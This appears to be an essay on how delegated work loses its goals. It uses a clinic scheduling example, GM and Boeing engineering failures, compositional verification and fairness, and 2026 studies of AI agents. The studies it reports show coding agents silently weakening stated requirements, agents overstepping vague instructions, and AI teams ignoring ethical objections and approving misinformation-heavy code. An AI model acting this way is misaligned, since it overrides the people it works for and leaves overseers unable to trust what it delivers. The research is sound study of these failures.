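The calculation also assumes that the predicted risks match how often patients actually miss appointments. If patients with a predicted risk of 0.25 miss only 15% of their appointments, the scheduler is double-booking at a true risk of 0.15, which implies a ratio of about 5.7. An agent that retrains the predictor could therefore nearly double the weight on doctors' time without changing the scheduler.

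The manager could instead decide the ratio and let the software calculate the threshold. They can judge, without reading code, how many patients' waits are as bad as one empty slot, and an answer of two gives a threshold of one third. Proxies and exclusions are harder to translate in this way. For example, no formula converts the decision to discard new patients' records into a value for their time.

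### When agents settle for less than the requirement

The double-booking threshold doesn't violate any requirement, because the specification leaves it to the builder. AI agents also depart from written requirements. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers an approach that would meet a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this "specification satisficing", after Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

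In one example, an agent was asked to write a function that repairs the faulty fields of a record with new data and preserves the sound ones. The agent first planned to do that, but then switched to a design that could overwrite sound fields, in order to keep an old error message that nobody had asked it to keep. In its reasoning it called the result "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

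Wang and Zhang looked for such choices by interrupting agents just before they wrote any code. Posing as the task's maintainers, they asked each agent where it had concluded that it could depart from a stated requirement, and why. Two other AI models sorted the answers from 113 long programming tasks, and one of the researchers decided the cases where the two models differed.

| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
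|---|---|---|
| It can be interpreted another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some of the cases it covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90, in 61 tasks | 227, in 105 tasks |

These are reports of what the agents were inclined to do, and some agents were still undecided, so the reports do not measure how often the agents failed. When left alone, GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded slightly more often on the 61 tasks with such reports (47.1%) than on the other 52 (40.9%).

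Asking the agents about their choices did help, though. After the agents reported their choices, Wang and Zhang told them that the requirements would stay as written and had them check each choice again. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate over four runs rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 53.3% to 57.1%. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Luna the question without casting the model as an adviser to the maintainers, it did no better than with no intervention.

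Conflicts between requirements were the rarest reason, but they most resemble the clinic's problem of limiting both doctors' idle time and patients' waiting. A programming benchmark has a test for each requirement, so the results will show when an agent weakens one, whereas the clinic will notice only if somebody measures the limit that the agent weakened.

### When agents guess

An instruction can also leave out something the agent needs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in that case. They built 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or undoing a release. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared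 one. The vaguest referred to the target with phrases like "the old one" when several things fitted the description. The correct action was the same in every version of a task.

The agents worked in isolated copies of the systems and didn't need permission for each step. A program then compared each copy before and after the run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it should have. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations of model and agent software. Depending on the combination, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

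Vague targets caused the most errors. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than they should, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Some agents did ask the user for clarification. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The rate also depended on the surrounding software. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex program as in another one. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, far behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

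The pattern in the questions is more likely to last. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the frequency did not rise steadily as the intention became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is missing, an agent can put its question into words. If it sees three branches, for example, it can ask which one the user meant. When the intention is vague, the agent has no such list to choose from. The clinic's threshold is even harder to ask about, because "Double-book when the risk is high" seems like a complete instruction, and an agent can carry it out by choosing a number.

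### Somebody else's module

Human builders often don't regard such choices as theirs to raise. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that people working before or after them were responsible for dealing with it. One, who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components, did not think it was his job to address bias in the output. He expected the next engineer to know about it and said that the "final responsibility" lay with the client. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer uses one to make gun barrels.

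Each of these positions is defensible on its own. In *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023) explains that modules split up the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions. If every builder in a chain relies on the next to weigh the harms, the finished system still has particular thresholds and exclusions, but nobody has considered them together.

The engineers paid more attention to problems that fitted inside a module. Privacy and measurable bias were the subject of laws, well-known scandals and established procedures. One researcher on military AI worried about statistical bias in the weapons' software, but less about any bias in his customers' decisions about where to point the weapons.

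Some engineers did look beyond their own part. One team removed the components of its face detection tool that would have made it easy to identify individuals. Another engineer, whose client had asked for "object tracking", watched the client's videos and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have recorded their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. She could not have learned this from the phrase "object tracking" alone, and an AI agent that receives only a specification may never see the videos.

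A sample of 27 people, some recruited through the researchers' contacts, can't show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus outline three possible responses. Companies could assign each ethical task to a definite role, which is easy to adopt but misses harms that belong to no one's role. They could strengthen the links between suppliers and customers, for example by having customers ask how a supplier obtained its data. Or they could abandon modularity and build with the people affected. One project of that kind, a patient intake form for community health workers, took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of fortnightly ones.

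### The ignition switch at General Motors

The worst outcome at the clinic is a long wait, but people died in two engineering cases that official investigators have documented in detail. In the first, the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small General Motors (GM) cars turned so easily that it could slip out of the "run" position on the road. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on GM's test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

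Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had known since early 2002 that it was too loose. Every set of samples that the supplier, Delphi, tested that January fell below the specification. In February, according to Fortune (2014), he had to choose between leaving the switch alone and delaying production to change it. A Delphi engineer had warned that a stiffer switch might crack, wear out early or develop electrical faults. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes DeGiorgio's reply that "under no circumstances" did he want to compromise its electrical performance. He approved the switch as it was, giving up resistance to accidental turning to protect electrical reliability and the production schedule.

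The rest of GM saw an approved part. Valukas (2014), a lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall had taken so long, told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the Cobalt investigators did not learn until 2013 that the switch had been below specification. GM slides published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) list an October 2004 report that the key turned too easily and might turn while driving. GM closed the report without action, using the code for "part met requirements". In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stiffer switch but left the part number unchanged. Investigators then spent years wondering why cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records.

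The people best placed to object sat on a GM committee. It brought together engineers from across the vehicle so that someone would recognise when a problem affected other functions (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In March 2005 the committee received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM's engineers knew that a stalled car lost its power steering and power brakes, but the ones investigating did not know that the airbags would stop working too. They treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience" (Valukas, 2014, quoted in GM Authority, 2014), so the committees debated whether a repair was worth its cost.

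GM took until 2009 to connect the airbag failures with whether the car was switched on, and four more years to trace them to the switch, as the chairman of the investigating subcommittee recounted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). An investigator for a dead driver's family made the discovery by taking two switches apart and comparing them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015 and agreed to pay $900 million.

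Some dispute that ignorance explains the "convenience" label. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of omitting documents that showed GM's top managers did consider stalling to be a safety defect. If the group is right, some people who could have objected knew enough to do so. On either account, the classification determined how urgently GM acted, and it was hard to find out who was accountable. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014).

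### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The final report of the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) and the report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) on the first crash describe how MCAS changed.

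In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It activated only when the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were both high. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A fault in just one of the aircraft's two angle sensors could now set it off, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected its action.

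Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Aviation rules don't allow one failure to cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about major effects, so the rating made a single sensor acceptable. The rating relied on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. As with the clinic's threshold, somebody had to choose that figure, in this case by deciding how slow a pilot the design should allow for. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. The Indonesian investigators found that the analysis had not considered repeated activations.

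Pilots could not see any of this because their manual did not describe MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided on pilot training had agreed to leave it out without knowing how powerful the new version was. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Had they known, those officials, the airlines and the pilots could have objected. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the design kept the single sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

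"Customer convenience" and "major" were both classifications that one group of engineers made and others relied on. They did more harm than an ordinary wrong setting because they determined how closely anyone else would examine the issue. A clinic could create the same problem by filing complaints about waiting under "comfort" and reviewing that category once a year.

### The case for leaving choices to builders

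Overseers should not make all these choices themselves, because that would use up the time that delegating the work was meant to save. Suppose the clinic's software involves 2,000 choices that its specifications leave open, ten of them value-laden. A manager who spent two minutes on each of the 2,000 would need about 67 hours.

Builders also know things that overseers don't. At GM, there was a real risk that a stiffer switch would crack, so a senior manager who simply ordered more resistance might have caused a different fault. DeGiorgio's knowledge was a good reason for him to have a say in the trade-off, though not for everyone else to remain unaware of it.

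Reopening choices can make the work worse. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash benefited from reconsidering one or two departures from a task. But on the 36 tasks where it had reported three or more, it succeeded 44.4% of the time after reconsidering them, compared with 54.2% without reconsidering. The sample is small, but Wang and Zhang suggest that the agent may have built its plan on those choices. Questions also take up the user's time. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked the user something in about 30% of the runs in which Ji and colleagues had stated the intended action in full, although in many of those runs the target was still vague.

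The defence is strongest for choices whose consequences stay with the builder. A slow sorting method slows the builder's own module, so the builder will hear about it and fix it, but the double-booking threshold burdens patients who have never heard of the scheduler. One reasonable policy is therefore to leave a choice to the builder unless a different answer would shift a burden onto someone outside the module.

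This policy is hard to apply from inside a module. Alves and colleagues counted the filter on brands and the missing purchase approval as one omission each, but only someone who knew the company's business could see that one mattered far more than the other. The GM engineers who called the stalls an inconvenience did not know what else the switch turned off, so they could have applied the policy honestly and still kept the matter to themselves.

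## Why a whole can miss its goal when every part meets its specification

Even if the clinic's builders wrote down every choice and every module passed its checks, the booking system could still treat patients badly. Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole and others don't, so whether this can happen depends on which properties the overseer cares about. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, calls a property "compositional" if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone. The paper proves that safety is not compositional, because two agents can each be safe alone on every input but unsafe together.

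### What carries over

Some properties carry over without any argument. If no module stores patients' postcodes, the booking system doesn't store them either.

Most useful properties depend on how modules affect one another, and for these computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning. They write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ when module M guarantees G as long as everything around it satisfies the assumption A. The basic rule derives a fact about two modules together from one fact about each:

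1. ⟨anything⟩ predictor ⟨A⟩
2. ⟨A⟩ scheduler ⟨P⟩
3. Therefore, ⟨anything⟩ predictor and scheduler together ⟨P⟩

Suppose P is that patients who book online get an answer within four seconds, and A is that the predictor answers every query within one second. The scheduler takes at most one second for its own calculations and queries the predictor at most three times, so if A holds, patients wait at most 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 seconds. Nobody has to study the two modules' code together to show this.

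*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains that this rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and that a suitable A exists whenever P is true. The second fact is of limited help because A can always be a complete description of the predictor. A useful assumption is much simpler than the module it describes but still strong enough to guarantee P, and finding one by hand is hard.

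The premises must also hold in the running system. A predictor that responds within a second in tests may take five seconds on a busy Monday morning. If the scheduler also reads the doctors' calendars, someone has to guarantee how fast the calendars respond.

Circular specifications need particular care. Suppose the scheduler must confirm an appointment once the reminder service has messaged the patient, and the reminder service must message the patient once the scheduler has confirmed. Both modules meet their specifications if neither does anything, but then no patient gets an appointment.

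Modules can safely rely on one another if someone checks all their obligations together. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train teams of AI agents this way in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent has a local obligation and may rely on the others to meet theirs, because a program has already verified that the agents can meet all the obligations at once and that doing so guarantees the team's safety rule. The method works for rules that forbid something from ever happening, and it needs a finite model of the environment.

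One of the examples from Adalat and colleagues can easily be adapted to a clinic. Two doctors have separate schedulers but share one interpreter, and the only rule is that the schedulers must not both book the interpreter for ten o'clock. If each scheduler may do only what is safe regardless of what the other does, neither can book that slot. If the second scheduler commits to leaving ten o'clock free, the first can book it. The reverse arrangement would be equally safe but would favour the other doctor's patients. Adalat and colleagues choose among safe sets of obligations by how much total reward the team earns, so whoever defined the reward would in effect decide who gets the interpreter.

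These methods don't yet extend to AI agents in general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general framework for verifying a system of several agents by verifying each part. It lists contracts between language-model agents as an open problem, because the same agent can respond differently each time.

### Assumptions that nobody guarantees

Like Meyer's courier, an AI agent has no obligations under its contract if the other side doesn't meet its terms. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees to keep refunds within an authorised limit, but only if another service supplies valid information about the limit.

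NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software shut down the engines too early, according to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software's engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but apparently nobody was responsible for ensuring that the software's assumption about the signals was true.

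Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is "a system property, not a component property", a line that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes from one of her books. Inspecting a valve can show that it is reliable, meaning it does what its specification requires, but its safety depends on the rest of the plant. In *Safety-III*, Leveson notes that a gun fires just as reliably in an empty desert as in a crowded shopping mall. She also applies the argument to hospitals, where shortening the emergency department's queue may cause trouble for the departments that admit its patients.

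Modules can still contribute to safety. Dulac and colleagues attribute the safety of air traffic control to its division into sectors, with carefully limited handovers between controllers and ample space between aircraft. Leveson's method starts with the losses that the whole system must avoid and works down to constraints on the components and their interactions. She objects to working in the other direction, by making each component reliable and expecting the system to be safe.

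Two abilities that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example in which one agent has ability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden result needs both. Each agent passes inspection alone. At the clinic, the management report might list the time and department of each missed appointment but not the patient's name, while the reminders give patients' names and times but not the department. Anyone with access to both could match the times and work out who missed a sexual health appointment.

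Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded sequences of AI tool use, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that such steps are common, but not that the combinations were dangerous.

### How filling in a specification can reveal a secret

Builders normally do no harm by choosing one of the options that a specification allows, a step programmers call refinement. Morgan (2009), in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, explains that refinement is useful in practice because people can refine their own small part of a large program without ruining their colleagues' work.

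Confidentiality is an exception. Suppose readers could identify individual patients from small numbers in the management report, so the specification requires adding a whole number between −5 and 5 to every count. A builder who always adds zero satisfies the specification but publishes the exact counts. Always adding three would also reveal them once readers found out. Morgan gives the simplest version of this "refinement paradox", in which a refinement may replace a secret that can have two values with one that can have only one, and so is no longer secret.

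Most requirements apply to each outcome separately, so they still hold when a builder rules out some of the permitted outcomes. But secrecy depends on how many possibilities an observer can't exclude, so a builder who settles on one permitted option can break it.

*A probabilistic approach to information hiding* recounts the computer scientist Bill Roscoe's objection that a system free to behave insecurely was never secure. By this argument, the clinic's specification was at fault because it should have required a random number. That is correct, but a manager could easily mistake the original clause for protection, and checking that every added number is within range would not reveal the mistake.

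Researchers have repaired the definition of refinement by adding a condition about what observers can learn. In Morgan's version, the finished program must leave an observer at least as uncertain about the secret as the specification would. He had to revise the condition several times because programs that satisfied early versions could still go wrong when used as parts of larger programs. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) similarly requires that no refinement give observers knowledge they couldn't get from the original model.

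### Local gains and a global loss

Builders can safely improve their modules separately if no module's choices affect another's results. Fazelpour and colleagues describe this as the easy case in their model of research, where one can find the better option for each decision and combine them. If two modules have choices x and y and results f and g, the total is f(x) + g(y), and raising either result raises the total. If the choices interact, the total is f(x, y) + g(x, y), and a builder who changes x to raise f may lower g by more, which reduces the total.

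Suppose the builders of the reminder service and the scheduler must each minimise their own module's daily costs. The reminder service's costs come from sending messages and rebooking patients who give up waiting, and the scheduler's come from doctors' idle time. The figures are invented.

| Reminders per patient | Double-booking | Reminder service's costs | Scheduler's costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
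| Two | No | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| One | No | $20 | $150 | $170 |
| One | Yes | $120 | $70 | $190 |
| Two | Yes | $170 | $20 | $190 |

The clinic starts with two reminders and no double-booking. The first builder drops a reminder and saves $20, but more patients miss their appointments and idle time costs $90 more. The second builder responds with double-booking, which cuts the cost of idle time by $80 but adds $100 in rebooking costs. Each builder's change improved their own module, but the total cost has nearly doubled. Neither builder can now cut their own costs by changing back alone.

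The modules here settle on a bad arrangement, unlike the designs with too many modules in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, which never settled. The manager could prevent this by charging each module for the harm it does to the other, since both builders would then prefer to stay with the first arrangement. But to set the charges, the manager has to know that reminders affect idle time and that double-booking affects rebooking.

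### Fair modules in an unfair system

Fairness can fail in combination even when each module treats people fairly by its own standard. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, define fairness for a single task as treating similar people similarly. If D(u, v) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, their chances of a good outcome may differ by at most that much:

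|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v).

In one of their constructions, two advertisers compete for a single space on a web page. One sells household goods and the other advertises jobs, and the household advertiser wins whenever both want to reach the same person. Suppose Una and Vera are equally qualified, so the jobs advertiser tries to reach each of them with probability 0.8. Una is more likely to buy household goods, so the household advertiser tries to reach her with probability 0.75 and Vera with probability 0.25. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is then:

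- Una: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2
- Vera: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6

Vera is three times as likely to see the job ad, although the jobs advertiser treated them identically and the household advertiser distinguished between them only by their interest in its products. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks where people differ in relevant ways, there are fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete like this, whatever rule decides the winner. They also show that components that look unfair alone can form a fair system, so testing the components alone can't show whether the system is fair.

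One remedy is to pick an advertiser at random and let only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Una and Vera each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the space is empty more often. Una's chance of seeing some advertisement falls from 0.95 to 0.775, and Vera's falls from 0.85 to 0.525.

A fix within one module can miss the people who most need it. Suppose the jobs advertiser notices that it reaches too few women and raises its bids for all women. If the household advertiser bids most for new mothers, the extra job advertisements go to other women. The advertisements may then reach as many women as men but still not reach new mothers. The jobs advertiser may be unable to detect this, because the law may forbid it to record who has children.

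### Who waits at the clinic

The clinic's predictor can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to an unfair result. Suppose patients in group A miss 10% of their appointments and those in group B miss 30%, and the predictor reports exactly these rates. The scheduler double-books when the predicted rate is above 25%, a threshold that follows from counting an empty slot as three times as bad as a wait. So it puts group B patients two to a slot and gives each group A patient a separate slot. If both patients in a shared slot come, one of them, chosen at random, waits 30 minutes.

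A patient from group B who turns up has a 0.7 chance of finding that the other patient has come too, and then a 0.5 chance of being the one who waits. The average wait is

0.7 × 0.5 × 30 = 10.5 minutes.

Patients in group A never wait. Both modules meet their specifications, and a better predictor can't help because this one makes no errors. The group B patients who wait have, by definition, kept their appointments.

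Adjusting the threshold doesn't help either. Any threshold between 10% and 30% gives the same result. Above 30%, the scheduler stops double-booking. Below 10%, it double-books everyone. If it still pairs patients within their own group, group A then waits longer, at 13.5 minutes, because the other patient in each pair is more likely to come.

The manager could tell the scheduler to ignore the predictions and choose at random who shares a slot. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group and 50 shared slots.

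| Who shares slots | Average wait, group A | Average wait, group B | Empty slots, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only group B | 0 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 14.5 |
| Patients chosen at random | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 22 |

Choosing at random makes the waits equal but leaves more slots empty. It also raises the average wait from 4.6 to 6 minutes across all patients who show up.

Real clinics have had this problem. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied a large specialty clinic in the United States whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments, and found that state-of-the-art scheduling would make these patients wait about 30% longer than others. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report, *Study*. Researchers are still developing prediction-based double-booking, which outperformed uniform rules in earlier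 studies cited in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), by three of the same researchers and a philosopher, treats the predictor and the scheduler as separate places to intervene. It compares four remedies with the standard system, which minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime.

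| Remedy | Module changed | Remaining racial gap in waiting | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all patients the same predicted risk | Predictor | None | 14% |
| Remove socio-economic data | Predictor | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | Scheduler | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Scheduler | Not statistically significant | 1% |

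The last remedy worked best, and it did not change the predictor. Removing socio-economic data from the predictor could still leave its predictions biased, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The last remedy requires giving the scheduler each patient's race, so a design rule that kept data on race out of every module, perhaps for fairness, would have ruled it out.

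Harris calls the remedy "a rare win-win-win situation" in *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. That is slightly too generous, because the schedule was 1% worse, and if Black patients get fewer of the bad slots, other patients probably get more of them. The researchers openly made the value judgment that this exchange is fair.

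### Obligations that add up to the goal

The remedy worked because it turned a requirement on the whole system into an instruction that one module could follow. As with contract-first decomposition, an overseer can govern a goal through modules only to the extent that someone can write it as local obligations that together guarantee it. An obligation is local if the module can meet it using only its own choices and what it receives through its interfaces.

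Equal waiting can be written this way. Suppose the manager requires that the average waits of groups A and B, among patients who turn up, differ by no more than two minutes. Three obligations would be enough:

- The predictor's rate for each group is within two percentage points of the true rate.
- The scheduler's timetable would, if the predicted rates were right, give the two groups average waits within one minute of each other.
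- The reminder service keeps its messages as they were when the predictor's builder measured the rates.

For a patient who comes to a shared slot, the average wait is 15 minutes times the chance that the other patient comes. An error of two percentage points in that chance changes the average wait by 0.3 minutes. The errors for the two groups can add up to at most 0.6 minutes, so the true difference is at most 1.6 minutes.

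The derivation assumes that patients miss appointments independently and that a delay never spreads to the next slot. Delays do spread on a busy day, so a real clinic would need a longer calculation and probably tighter obligations.

The scheduler could meet its obligation by never double-booking, which would eliminate waits but leave doctors idle. The manager therefore needs a fourth obligation, a limit on empty slots, and has to decide how many to accept in exchange for fairer waits. *Position* (2026), a paper on groups of interacting language models, reports a similar failure in systems that satisfied measures of fairness by abandoning their tasks.

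## Experiments in which teams of AI agents divided the work

The clinic's manager could write obligations that together guaranteed fair waits, but when an AI orchestrator divides the work, it decides which parts of the goal to pass on, and to whom. Several studies published in 2026 help to measure how much of the goal is lost when the work is divided. They compared the results of one AI agent with those of a team of agents running on the same model and doing the same job.

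### The same job for one agent and for a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents twelve jobs in which making money conflicted with treating people well. The study came mainly from Anthropic, and its main experiments used the company's Claude models.

Ten of the jobs were consultancy proposals. Shen and colleagues modelled each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. That request was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. In the team, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The lone agent received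 a list of the same roles and had to imagine the consultants' discussion before writing, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between its proposals and the team's.

The other two jobs were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection that included fake news, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI project manager split each job into tickets for AI coders, who worked in a shared set of files. A coder needed another coder's approval to finish a ticket, and the coders had no other way to communicate.

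Every result received a business score and an ethics score. AI graders gave the proposals both scores, from 1 to 7. The ethics questions came from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and covered matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy. Shen and colleagues say that this score measures how well agents keep to their developer's published standard, not whether they are ethical in every sense. The software needed no graders because its business scores were article views and cost per patient, and its ethics scores were the share of misinformation and the share of sepsis cases missed.

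With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics. On the proposals, lone agents' average ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the teams'. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earn high ethics scores. Lone agents refused more often, and when an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal.

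AI graders might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, and to give no credit for hedging. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave lone agents' proposals 0.72 and teams' proposals 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were paid members of the public, and only one rated each proposal, so nobody knows how much they would have agreed with each other. Still, such a large gap between lone agents and teams is unlikely to come from the graders alone.

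Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various rules about who could email whom. The team's structure made little difference to the ethics score, which depended much more on how many of the agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

### Dropped constraints and ignored objections

Transcripts of the agents' work suggest two main reasons for the gap. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, often did it without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. And when other agents did object, their colleagues ignored the objection or worked around it.

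In one run of the bank's request, the lone agent refused to help the bank profit from poor and minority borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting areas where households earn less than $45,000, with loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to document business reasons that would stand up to a regulator. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Shen and colleagues think that training agents to be helpful contributes to this, because the agents tend to go along with a colleague's request and add a warning rather than reject it.

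In the news job, the instructions were to reach five million views while keeping misinformation below 5% of the recommended articles. In one pair of runs, the lone agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a high risk of misinformation pushed an article down the list. One member of the team wrote a guide to its program that gave reducing misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the ranking code, which used

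0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence in that score.

This put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations and 20% of the lone agent's. The team's articles had 4.1 million views and the lone agent's had 2.7 million.

The team's formula doesn't include views, so the team may not have been choosing profit over truth. The formula would be a sensible way to list suspicious articles for a moderator, so the coder may have misunderstood what the list was for. The extra views came from the data, in which Shen and colleagues had given misinformation more readers, and at least some of the teams' business success may therefore have been accidental. The error is no less serious for an overseer, who would have found the right goal in the guide and the opposite in the code. Even the guide had changed the goal slightly, since it set the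 limit on misinformation at 20%.

Coders did not reliably catch such errors when approving another coder's work. In one run, the agent writing an evaluation script had no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised it. It asked the agent building the ranking engine to approve the script. That agent's own method was more balanced, but it approved the script without mentioning the difference. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket if the tests passed.

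### Models with smaller gaps

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three kinds of job when Shen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethics disadvantage fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for the proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 for sepsis. The lone agents' scores changed little on these jobs, so most of the improvement came from the teams. The teams' business advantage on the proposals also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062, which leaves less reason to use a team. A few teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, for example on building a car factory and on influencing voters.

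For news recommendations, lone agents and teams both behaved better with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them did not change significantly. Shen and colleagues guess that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 more heavily for safety in this sort of work. If so, such training can close the gap on one job but not on another.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between teams and lone agents on the proposals, but the reasons are not reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly, and lone agents frequently scored higher than they did on business.

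Some of the same researchers then repeated the comparison with later models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two software jobs to teams of one project manager and eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

| Model | Team's disadvantage, share of sepsis cases caught | Team's disadvantage, share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
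|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

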